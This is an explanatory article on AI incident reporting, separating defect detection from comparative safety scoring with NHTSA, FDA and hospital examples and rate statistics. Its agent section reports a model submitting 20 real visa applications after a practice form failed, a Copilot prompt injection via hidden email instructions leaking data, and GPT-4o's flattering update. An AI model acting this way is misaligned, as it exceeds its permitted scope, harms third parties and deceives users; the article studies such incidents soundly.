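# Defect Detection and Safety Comparison in AI Incident Reporting

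## What two jobs can an incident report do?

In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, published crash counts for automated vehicles by manufacturer and warned that they could not be used to compare manufacturers' safety. The agency had collected the counts to find faults, and they were useful for that purpose. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a guide to the order behind the data, the agency wants timely notice of crashes that may point to safety defects. If a report describes a driver-assistance system steering a car into a parked truck, engineers have reason to examine that system, however many such cars the manufacturer has on the road. Comparing manufacturers' safety requires both the number of cars each has on the road and the distance those cars drove, neither of which the order obliges companies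 to supply.

AI incident reporting is the collection of accounts of harms and near misses involving AI systems in use. Some accounts come from companies that are legally required to report, and others come from users, researchers and journalists. People use these accounts in two ways. *Defect detection* means using reports to discover that a particular fault exists so that someone can fix it. *Comparative safety scoring* means using data to estimate whether one developer's systems cause less harm than another's when people use them for the same purpose. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) treats these as different measurement objectives and argues that data can serve the first well but fail to support the second. The field has not settled which of the two it wants, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) still lists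 the purpose of incident reports among the unanswered questions.

### The basic terms

Alder and Birch are two invented chatbots from rival companies. Parents and nurses ask both how much medicine to give a child. A father tells Alder that his daughter weighs 44 pounds. Alder drops the unit, calculates the dose for a child of 44 kilograms instead of 20, and recommends more than twice the right amount.

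If he gives her that dose and she falls ill, the event is an *incident*, meaning that an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If he reads the label on the bottle and stops, it is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as one kind of incident, and the laws that require reports each define the term differently.

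A *defect* is a fault in a system, its safeguards or its design that can cause harm again until someone fixes it. The dropped unit is a defect because it was there before the father typed anything and can affect anyone else who uses the same version of Alder. NHTSA's booklet for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, similarly describes a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a whole group of vehicles of the same design. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, uses the broader word "flaw" for any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

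*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the opportunity for harm to occur. For dosing errors, that means conversations about doses. Alder may also hold millions of conversations about homework, but these do not belong in the total because none of them could have produced an overdose. Dividing a count of incidents by a measure of exposure, called the *denominator*, gives the *incident rate*. For self-driving cars, an obvious candidate for the denominator is miles driven autonomously. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California's records of those miles to turn counts into rates.

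*Capture* is the share of qualifying incidents that someone notices and reports. It can be high. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Public databases of AI incidents capture a much smaller share. Mengesha and colleagues judge that databases built on news stories contain only a fraction of AI harms and over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

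The *reporting threshold* is the rule that decides which incidents a company must report. If Alder's company had to report every dosing error, and Birch's only those that put a child in hospital, their totals would count different things. The last factor is *case mix*, the differences in users, tasks and conditions that make one system's work riskier than another's. For example, a system that gives doses to tired parents is riskier because they may miss an error that a nurse would usually spot.

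### Searching for a fault

Suppose the father sends his conversation log to Alder's developer. An engineer enters the same question twenty times into the same version of the model and gets the oversized dose eighteen times. When she gives the weight in kilograms, the error disappears. That one log was enough for her to confirm that the defect exists and can recur, and to learn roughly where to look.

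Detection is a search, and for a search the detail in a report matters more than the number of reports. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the user's location and the route by which the user reached the model, such as a website or another company's product. Most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Missing reports, on the other hand, do limited damage. If a hundred other parents met the same error and kept quiet, the engineer can still find it, provided that one report arrives. (A fault that nobody reports is another matter.)

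Near misses are as useful as incidents for finding defects. The father's log exposes the same fault whether or not the girl swallowed the medicine. Near misses are also far more common, at least in medicine. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

Few reports are as conclusive as this log. More often an investigator begins with a *signal*, a pattern in reports that justifies an investigation but does not yet prove a defect. NHTSA sets no minimum number of reports for opening an investigation. Its staff do weigh complaints about a vehicle against the number built and their years on the road, so exposure also helps in finding defects. Staff use it to tell a trend from a few isolated complaints, and a rough figure may be enough for that.

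The father's log can't show whether Alder is safer than Birch, because Birch may make the same mistake or a worse one. The log also doesn't record how many parents asked Alder about doses that year or how many of them got a sound answer.

### Estimating a rate

To compare the chatbots, one has to ask how much harm each causes per unit of use. The answer is an estimate, and a mistake in any ingredient carries through to the result. A raw count of reports, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, mixes the willingness to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per unit of exposure. In symbols,

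reports = exposure × incident rate × capture

Of the three terms on the right, only the incident rate describes harm per unit of use, and even that depends on who the users are. Suppose that both companies work to the same reporting threshold, and that the figures for one year of dosing questions are these:

| | Alder | Birch | Which looks safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 10 | Birch |
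| Dosing conversations | 20 million | 2 million | |
| Reported incidents per million conversations | 2 | 5 | Alder |
| Capture | 10% | 50% | |
| Actual incidents per million conversations | 20 | 10 | Birch |
| Actual incidents per million, parents only | 22 | 40 | Alder |
| Actual incidents per million, nurses only | 2 | 2.5 | Alder |

Birch has fewer reports because it has fewer users, and dividing by exposure gives Alder the lower rate. But Alder's company hears of only one incident in ten, while Birch's hears of one in two. Correcting for that difference gives Birch the lower rate. The last two rows deal with case mix. Parents account for 90% of Alder's dosing conversations and only 20% of Birch's, so the many nurses who catch Birch's errors lower its overall rate. Alder does less harm among parents and slightly less among nurses. On these figures it is the safer choice for either group,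 even though it is the product with the proven defect.

In practice, evaluators seldom have the data to get this far down the table. According to Mengesha and colleagues, data on deployment and use do not exist or are not public for most kinds of AI harm. Capture is even harder to establish, because it requires an independent way of finding unreported incidents. A reliable comparison also requires good data for both Alder and Birch. If Alder's record were excellent and Birch's patchy, an evaluator could calculate a reliable rate for Alder but could not reliably compare it with Birch's.

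Lin and colleagues also point out that the incidents counted may not represent the kind of safety being claimed, a problem that no calculation can fix. Even a perfect table of dosing incidents would not show which chatbot responds better to a suicidal teenager. These data could support the claim that Alder is safer for dosing questions, but not that it is safer overall.

### Why a defect and a rate can point in different directions

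A system can have a low incident rate and a serious defect. Suppose the dropped unit causes one of Alder's twenty incidents per million conversations. Fixing the defect would lower the rate to nineteen, which few buyers would notice. But the defect more than doubles a child's dose almost every time someone gives a weight in pounds. It causes so few incidents only because few of Alder's current users give weights in pounds. If an American pharmacy chain put Alder into its app, the overdoses could multiply with no change to the software.

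Birch might have the opposite problem. It does nearly twice as much harm as Alder among parents, but suppose its engineers go through the logs and find nothing in common between the harmful answers. One came from misreading a typing error, another relied on outdated advice, and a third left out a warning about a second medicine. When the engineers enter the same questions again, Birch usually answers correctly. A regulator might well call this general unreliability a design defect, but engineers could not find it from a single report or fix it with a single repair. To detect it, someone has to count the harm and divide by the amount of use.

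The two jobs also require different ways of counting. An engineer would treat fifty logs of the dropped unit as one finding, while someone estimating a rate would count them as fifty incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether repeat occurrences of a failure should count as one incident or many. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents (systems that act through software tools). Its method is close to the engineer's, with one record for a whole campaign of attacks and multiple reports of the same event merged. This suits readers looking for examples of how agents fail, so Kumar and colleagues offer the catalogue for finding cases and checking what safety tests leave out, but rule out using it to estimate failure rates.

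Regulators in older fields give similar advice about their own reports. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, discourages using voluntary reports from pilots and other aviation staff to establish distributions or trends, but adds that they "may be very effective for identifying hazards". The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* against using its reports to compare rates of harm across devices, partly because of under-reporting and a lack of information about how often people use each device. These are the same problems of capture and exposure that changed the order of Alder and Birch. The FDA nonetheless reviews every report it receives.

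| | Defect detection | Comparative safety scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does this fault exist, and can it cause harm again? | How much harm does this system cause per unit of use, relative to another system doing the same work? |
| Unit of analysis | One fault, traced through a single case or a group of similar cases | All relevant use of each system over a set period |
| Data needed | A detailed account of what happened, with the version and conditions, ideally enough to reproduce the failure | Incident counts under one reporting threshold, with exposure, capture and case mix, for both systems |
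| Typical user | A developer's engineer or a regulator's defect investigator | A buyer, an insurer or a regulator choosing between systems |
| Most feared error | Missing a real fault, which goes on causing harm | Ranking the more harmful system as the safer one |

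## How do reports reveal a defect?

Getting from a first report to a working repair takes eight steps. Someone notices an event and reports it to a person who can act on it. That person decides whether it deserves attention (triage), groups it with similar cases and judges whether the group amounts to a signal. Investigators then collect records, establish a cause, see that the maker applies a remedy and check that the remedy worked. A case can fail at any of these steps. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation carries out the whole sequence for cars and publishes enough of its files for outsiders to follow a case.

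### Notice and triage

The office learns of possible faults from car owners' complaints, companies' reports of automated-vehicle crashes under the Standing General Order, and early-warning data that manufacturers file under a 2000 law. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025), the early-warning data must include claims that a defect killed or injured someone, along with counts of property-damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports (accounts of failures from sources such as dealers and fleets). About 273 manufacturers file data under these rules each year.

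A good first report describes what happened, when and where it happened, and the exact product and version involved. It also includes a way to contact the reporter, because first accounts tend to leave out something the investigator later needs. Many reports lack some of these details. Eric Hein, a member of the public, sent NHTSA letters about 36 fatal crashes involving truck trailers, and the agency found that only 12 identified the trailer precisely enough for the early-warning rules.

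Reports can also arrive long after a crash, because a manufacturer only has to report it once it receives a claim. In one fatal crash that Hein raised, the lawsuit came about 27 months later, so a manufacturer could have followed the rules and still told NHTSA nothing for two years. Hein also pointed out that one trailer maker was missing from the data. The agency checked and found that the company had not submitted its production and summary figures for several quarters.

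NHTSA can open a file on an alleged defect after only a few reports, even if none involves a crash. Anyone may petition the agency to investigate a defect, and on 23 September 2026 it received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's opening document, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists four reports for an estimated 1,000 vehicles, with no crashes, injuries or deaths. Three are social-media videos that the petitioner linked to, and the fourth is a complaint to the agency that may be the petition itself. Sixteen days after the petition arrived, NHTSA had opened a file and assigned an investigator.

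NHTSA opened that file only to decide whether to grant the petition, so it has not yet begun a defect investigation or found a defect. Four reports for 1,000 vehicles also do not establish a rate, because the document does not record how often those cars drove through school zones. A low threshold for opening a file is still appropriate when searching for defects, because a false alarm takes some staff time, whereas ignoring a real fault leaves cars speeding past schools.

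A single serious event can also lead to an investigation. On 23 January 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, told NHTSA that one of its cars had struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica earlier that day. The child, who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, had minor injuries. The office opened an investigation based on that crash alone. Waymo filed its formal report under the Standing General Order five days after its first notice.

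Triage can miss defects that have not yet caused a crash. NHTSA's Standing General Order covers crashes, so it does not require a report when a car speeds through a school zone without hitting anyone. NHTSA depends on bystanders with phones to learn about that kind of near miss.

### Grouping cases and finding a signal

Investigators next sort reports by what went wrong, and the categories they choose affect what they find. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) repeats an example of two crashes that involved the same self-driving vehicle and caused similar harm. Unexpected braking caused one crash, and a misidentified stop sign caused the other. A database that files both under "vehicle collision" would hide this difference, and an engineer who searched them for a common fault would waste time.

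Categories can also be too narrow. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance and another that drives past warning flares may seem unrelated. In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, grouped such cases in a letter to the industry, calling them a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that Morrison named neither companies nor specific incidents. Developers could learn from the letter which weakness to work on, but it did not help buyers choose between developers.

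An engineer can judge a few detailed cases by reading them, but drug regulators' databases hold millions of reports about thousands of products. Regulators therefore also use *disproportionality analysis*, a statistical search for events that make up an unusually large share of one product's reports. It doesn't require data on how many people take the drug, because it compares reports only with other reports.

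Take an invented drug, X, and suppose that the event of interest is liver injury:

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | *a* = 12 | *b* = 188 | 200 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 40 | *d* = 3,960 | 4,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* divides the event's share of reports on X by its share of reports on everything else:

[*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (12/200) / (40/4,000) = 0.06/0.01 = 6

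The share of reports that mention liver injury is six times as high for X as for other drugs. One common screening rule requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. X easily meets all three thresholds, with a statistic of about 39, so someone should read the twelve reports.

X can have a ratio of 6 without being six times as likely to injure the liver. Suppose that 2 million people take X and 4 million take the other drugs. Then X has 6 reported liver injuries per million users and the other drugs have 10, so the *reported* rate for X is lower. The ratio is high because people report so little else about X. It has 100 reports of all kinds per million users, against 1,000 per million for the other drugs. Multiplying the ratio of 6 by X's relative rate of overall reporting (100 / 1,000 = 0.1) gives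 0.6, the ratio of the reported liver injury rates. An analyst cannot do that multiplication without usage data, and even with it the answer would depend on capture.

The ratio can also miss a real problem. If publicity about nausea brought in 1,000 more reports on X, the share describing liver injury would fall from 6% to 1%, and the ratio would drop to 1 even though the number of liver injuries had not changed. A news story about X and liver injury would raise the ratio.

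As with its medical-device reports, the FDA warns users of its drug database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, that they cannot use it to calculate how often a side effect occurs in the population. It notes that events are under-reported, that the agency does not require proof that the drug caused the event, that some reports contain too little detail to evaluate, and that publicity and a drug's time on the market influence who reports.

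The method can also be used outside medicine. If dosing errors made up 6% of the reports on one chatbot and 1% of the reports on others, that would be a good reason to test the first chatbot for dosing errors. The reports would have to identify the product and use the same categories of failure. An analyst would also have to remove duplicates first, since many reports of a single viral screenshot could otherwise account for the whole difference.

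### Investigation, cause and remedy: Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA usually starts an investigation with a *preliminary evaluation*, in which it collects information from the manufacturer, and may go on to an *engineering analysis* with more detailed tests. If the evidence points to a safety defect, the agency can ask for a recall and, as a last resort, order one. Most manufacturers start a recall before they are ordered to. For a self-driving car, a recall may only require a software update, with no visit to a garage.

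The Waymo case began with one video. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came to a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), covers a fleet of about 2,000 vehicles and lists only this event, which came from the media. It shows no complaints to the agency and no early-warning reports.

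Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about 2 million a week. From this rough exposure figure, the investigators reasoned that the car in Atlanta was unlikely to have been the first to do this, so they looked for other cases.

On 24 November, the office's director emailed Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district, which had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall. Cameras probably helped the district count these cases. At least one of its buses had cameras on the stop arm, which photograph vehicles that fail to stop. In a city without such cameras, many of the same events might have gone unrecorded.

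On 3 December the office sent a formal demand for records, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It is a good guide to what an investigation needs beyond the original report. For each incident, the office asked for:

- the time, the GPS position and the version of the driving system, in enough detail to identify individual software and hardware updates;
- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it;
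- a reconstruction of the path the system had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users;
- any part that remote staff had played, and how Waymo had first learned of the event.

It also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020, Waymo's own account of the cause, and the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. That number measures exposure to this particular fault, so it is a much better denominator than miles driven.

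Few reporters could supply any of this evidence. A parent on the pavement sees a car pass a bus, but the rest of the evidence is in the company's logs. NHTSA can obtain those logs because it can legally fine a company up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer. An investigator without that power can get them only if the developer is willing to share them and hasn't deleted them.

Waymo had meanwhile changed its software. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a report by the website CarComplaints, dates the fault to the release of 20 August 2025 and later versions, up to the release of 5 November. Waymo told NHTSA that every affected vehicle had the update by 17 November, and it filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The faulty releases were no longer in use when the office sent its questions, so only records could show how they had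 behaved.

The next cases showed how easy it is to miss that events of the same kind can have two different causes. On 12 January 2026, well after the update, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not order recalls, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms.

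On a stop-arm camera, this event would look much like the earlier ones. But if the worker's answer caused it, an update that made the software keep the car stopped would not have prevented it. The fix might be to change the wording of the question, the worker's view of the scene, or the rule that lets a remote answer override a stop. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus, which is relevant to whether Waymo's cars do this more often than human drivers but does not help find the defect.

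The last step is to check that the remedy worked, which is still unresolved in this case. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a completed recall was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It closed its earlier evaluation in favour of this query. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, as *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

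Neither fact is strong evidence about the rate. The recalled software was in use for less than three months, while the period after the update lasted almost a year, with schools and investigators watching for Waymo cars. More incidents would probably have come to light in the second period even if the update had reduced the risk per encounter. Waymo's clean record since March is also hard to interpret, because schools were closed for part of that time and a citation is issued only if someone sees the event and acts on it. Knowing the number of encounters with stopped buses before and after the update would make the rates much easier to compare.

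But NHTSA doesn't need a rate to justify the query. Some of these cars kept passing school buses after a recall that was supposed to prevent this, which is enough reason to look for a cause again.

Some remedies leave the fault in place and keep the system away from the conditions that trigger it. In another Waymo recall, NHTSA describes software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While its engineers worked on a permanent fix, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, and every affected vehicle had these interim changes by 20 April 2026. Such measures can protect people quickly, but later checks must cover the restrictions as well as the software, because the danger returns if a car operates outside the restrictions.

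### Tracing a fault in an AI agent

An AI agent that books a flight or edits a program leaves no skid marks, and much of what an investigator needs exists only if someone chose to record it. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for such cases, adapted from methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. It treats an incident as the end of a chain with three kinds of cause:

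| Kind of cause | What it covers | Records that help to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), and the *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to its tools | System documentation, logs of changes between versions, logs from each software component |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools available, and the information the agent meets while working | User prompts, web pages and other inputs, tool versions, permissions and error messages |
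| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe an input, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for visible flaws in what an agent does, without assuming that it thinks as people do. In their example, a coding agent is adding payments to a website. If it overlooks code that already does part of the job, that is a failure of observation. If it builds its own form for card numbers instead of using the payment company's safer one, that is a failure of decision-making. The two failures need different repairs, but a user might report both as "the agent wrote bad code".

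Under the framework, a report should give the exact model and system version, the tools involved, and settings such as the random seed and the *temperature* (which controls how randomly the model chooses words). Full logs often contain private or commercially sensitive material, so Ezell and colleagues propose that developers store them and release them to investigators on request. In serious cases, investigators might also need access to the same version of the model, in the same software environment, to replay the incident.

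A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows how much an outsider can learn without those records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft patched the flaw after they reported it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. Without knowing that, an outsider can't judge whether the patch dealt with the cause.

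### The visa forms

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It lists four kinds of unintended action, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Anthropic named none of the organisations involved and gave less detail than usual, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

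A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that a model under test had submitted one visa application through the department's public website in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them. According to Hoefer (2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. All 20 applications were incomplete.

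The framework's contextual factors are the easiest to see. The practice page did not load, and the model had a tool for live web access that could reach the real page. To identify system factors, an investigator would want to know whether any code was supposed to block submissions outside the test, and whether training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks almost regardless of the consequences.

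The cognitive error is harder to identify. The model failed at understanding if it treated the live site as part of the exercise, or at decision-making if it recognized that the site was real and submitted the form anyway. Both are plausible. In a follow-up on separate, more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had found both a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the model was on the real internet and a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. To determine which error led to the visa form submission, an investigator would start with the model's written reasoning from the moment the practice page failed, along with the instructions and pages it received. Even that might not be conclusive, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrived at an action.

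Anthropic was slow to notice the incidents, even though it had run the tests itself. The first visa application was submitted in May, and Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. Reviews of test transcripts revealed the wider pattern, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Those reviews were possible only because the transcripts still existed. Ezell and colleagues write that Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. If the 30-day limit had applied to these tests, the record of the May application would have been gone by the end of June.

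*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for internal evaluations. Like Waymo's weather restrictions, this keeps the system away from the conditions in which it failed. It should prevent a repeat in those tests, but it doesn't change the model's tendency to look for another form. Engineers could test for that tendency by putting the same model in a sealed environment with a broken practice page and a convincing imitation of the live site, then counting how often it submits the form on the imitation site.

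In October 2026, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the practices call for tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence, a reconstruction of what the agent did, an analysis of root causes, and stronger controls before the system runs again. They also cover near misses.

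### Why software faults spread widely and reproduce badly

Every copy of a software release contains the same code, so a defect in one copy is in all of them, whereas a cracked bracket may affect only the cars from one bad batch. Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles, although the reports concerned a few dozen events at most in Austin and Atlanta, because any car running the faulty releases could have done the same thing at the same kind of bus stop. Copies of a language model also share their faults, though a fault may appear only with certain inputs. One update can repair every copy at once, but it can also introduce a new defect just as fast.

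Reproducing the fault is often the hard part. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a harmful answer once and a sound one the next time. The dropped unit in Alder, the invented chatbot, appeared in 18 of 20 attempts, which made it easy to confirm. Suppose that another fault appears once in 50 attempts. If each attempt is independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

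1 − (1 − 0.02)^*n*

An engineer who tries the question 20 times has about a 33% chance of seeing the fault at least once, so she might well see nothing wrong and close an accurate report. She would need 149 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. She might reproduce the fault much sooner with the original seed and settings, provided that the version and the surrounding software are also the same.

Reports that name the same product may not describe the same system, because developers often change models, system prompts and scaffolding, sometimes without changing the product's name. A report that gives only a product name and "last month" could refer to several different systems. Even with every record available, the cause of a problem can be hard to find. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI later offered only a hypothesis,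 which Ezell and colleagues quote, that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

Randomness also makes it harder to check whether a repair worked. If a fault used to appear once in 50 attempts, 20 clean answers after the repair are weak evidence, because the unrepaired model would produce the same result about two-thirds of the time. After 149 clean answers, the engineer can be fairly confident that the fault has at least become rarer for that question in that version. The next update may bring it back, so she should keep the question and run it again on each new release.

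## What does a fair comparison of incident rates require?

An engineer can test a repair by putting the same question to the same model repeatedly. Nobody can rerun a year of public use, so anyone comparing two developers has to work from the reports that happened to arrive. The easiest method is to count them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies tell investors about AI risk, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. The study draws its incidents from media coverage, which it warns gives too much weight to large companies in the English-speaking world. OpenAI and Alphabet also run the two most popular chatbots, so they could easily top such a list even if their products were safer than average.

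### From hazard to count

Suppose two developers, A and B, have AI agents that do the same office work. Customers used A's agent for 10 million hours last year, and it caused 20 incidents, or 2 per million hours. We call this true incident rate the *hazard*, to distinguish it from the *reported rate*, which is all an outsider can calculate. A monitors its customers' use closely, so 18 of the 20 incidents (90%) were reported.

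Customers used B's agent for only 2 million hours, at a hazard of 5 per million. It caused 10 incidents, and B, which hardly monitors anything, reported 20% of them, or 2. Since each count is exposure × hazard × capture, the ratio of A's count to B's is the product of three other ratios:

| | Developer A | Developer B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (million hours) | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Hazard (incidents per million hours) | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
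| Capture | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Expected reports | 18 | 2 | 5 × 0.4 × 4.5 = 9 |
| Reported rate (reports per million hours) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 |

B's agent is 2.5 times as hazardous as A's, but A's raw incident count is nine times B's. That ratio is the product of A's hours (5 times B's), capture (4.5 times) and hazard (0.4 times), and only hazard measures safety. Dividing by hours removes the factor of 5, but A's rate is still nearly twice B's because of the difference in capture. A fair comparison has to adjust for capture as well as hours.

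The ratio of incident rates can be correct even when capture is low, as long as capture is equal across companies or known for each one. If A had also reported only 20% of its incidents, it would have filed 4 reports, for a rate of 0.4 per million hours against B's 1.0, and the ratio would have been correct.

An evaluator who knows only the reported rates can still calculate how unequal capture would have to be to reverse the ranking. Here, A's capture would have to be more than 1.8 times B's, which is plausible. In drug safety, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating a calculation with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for under-reporting. If capture at two AI developers could differ by even a factor of two, a ratio of 1.8 between their reported rates doesn't show which has the higher true rate. Unequal capture would be a much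 less plausible explanation for a ratio of 30.

### Why capture differs so much

Mengesha and colleagues list six obstacles an incident must get past before it appears in a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm and must recognise it as an AI failure. A record must exist and survive, and it must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Losses at these stages compound. If 80% of incidents get past each one, 26% get past all six. If 70% do, only 12% get past all six. So a company that does slightly worse than its rival at every stage can have less than half as large a share of its incidents recorded.

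English hospitals have had a denominator for years, but their experience suggests that having one is not enough for a fair comparison. The hospital regulator was using reported safety incidents per 100 admissions to help judge how safe each hospital was. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, compared those rates with other measures and found practically no correlation between a hospital's reporting rate and its risk-adjusted death rate (−0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1). Reporting was somewhat higher where staff said their hospital encouraged it (0.26) and lower where they said the hospital punished people involved in incidents (−0.18).

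These correlations are weak, and a death rate is a crude measure of safety. But they don't support treating a high reporting rate as a sign of danger, and Howell and colleagues advise against using the rates to assess hospital safety. A regulator that penalised the hospitals with the most reports might well be targeting those where staff felt free to speak.

Capture can also differ because people look harder for harm in one group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes drugs that discolour urine. Patients who take them get more tests, and the tests find prostate cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so the drugs appear to cause cancer. AI developers create the same distortion when they invest in monitoring. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents for insurers,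 lists investment in detection as one of the biases in the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose.

To estimate capture, an evaluator needs a second list of incidents compiled independently of the company's reports. Suppose a customer survey finds ten incidents involving B's agent, and B had reported two of them. That suggests a capture of 20%, but with only ten incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Dividing B's reported rate of 1.0 by those limits gives a hazard between 1.8 and 40 per million hours. The survey would also be misleading if customers remember the incidents that B was most likely to report.

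### How much could be chance?

Even with perfect data on exposure and capture, B's two reports might easily have been none, or five. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when incidents occur independently at a steady average rate. *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval*, a guide for medical researchers, sets out how to get an exact 95% interval from it. For an observed count *k*, the limits are the averages that satisfy

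P(*k* or more events, if the average is the lower limit) = 0.025

P(*k* or fewer events, if the average is the upper limit) = 0.025

The CDC, the US public-health agency, publishes a table of multipliers for every count from 1 to 99, so nobody has to solve these equations by hand. For B's two reports, the multipliers are 0.121 and 3.612, which give limits of 0.24 and 7.2.

| | Reports | 95% interval for the expected count | Reported rate per million hours | Hazard per million hours, if capture is known exactly |
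|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 18 | 10.7 to 28.4 | 1.8 (1.1 to 2.8) | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.2) |
| Developer B | 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 1.0 (0.12 to 3.6) | 5.0 (0.6 to 18) |

The last column shows that even an evaluator who knew both capture figures exactly could not conclude from these reports that B's agent is more hazardous, because its hazard could plausibly be below 1. US health statisticians would not print B's rate, because its 95% interval is about 350% as wide as the rate itself. According to *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, the National Center for Health Statistics now replaces a death rate with an asterisk if it rests on fewer than 10 deaths or if its 95% interval is wider than 160% of the rate.

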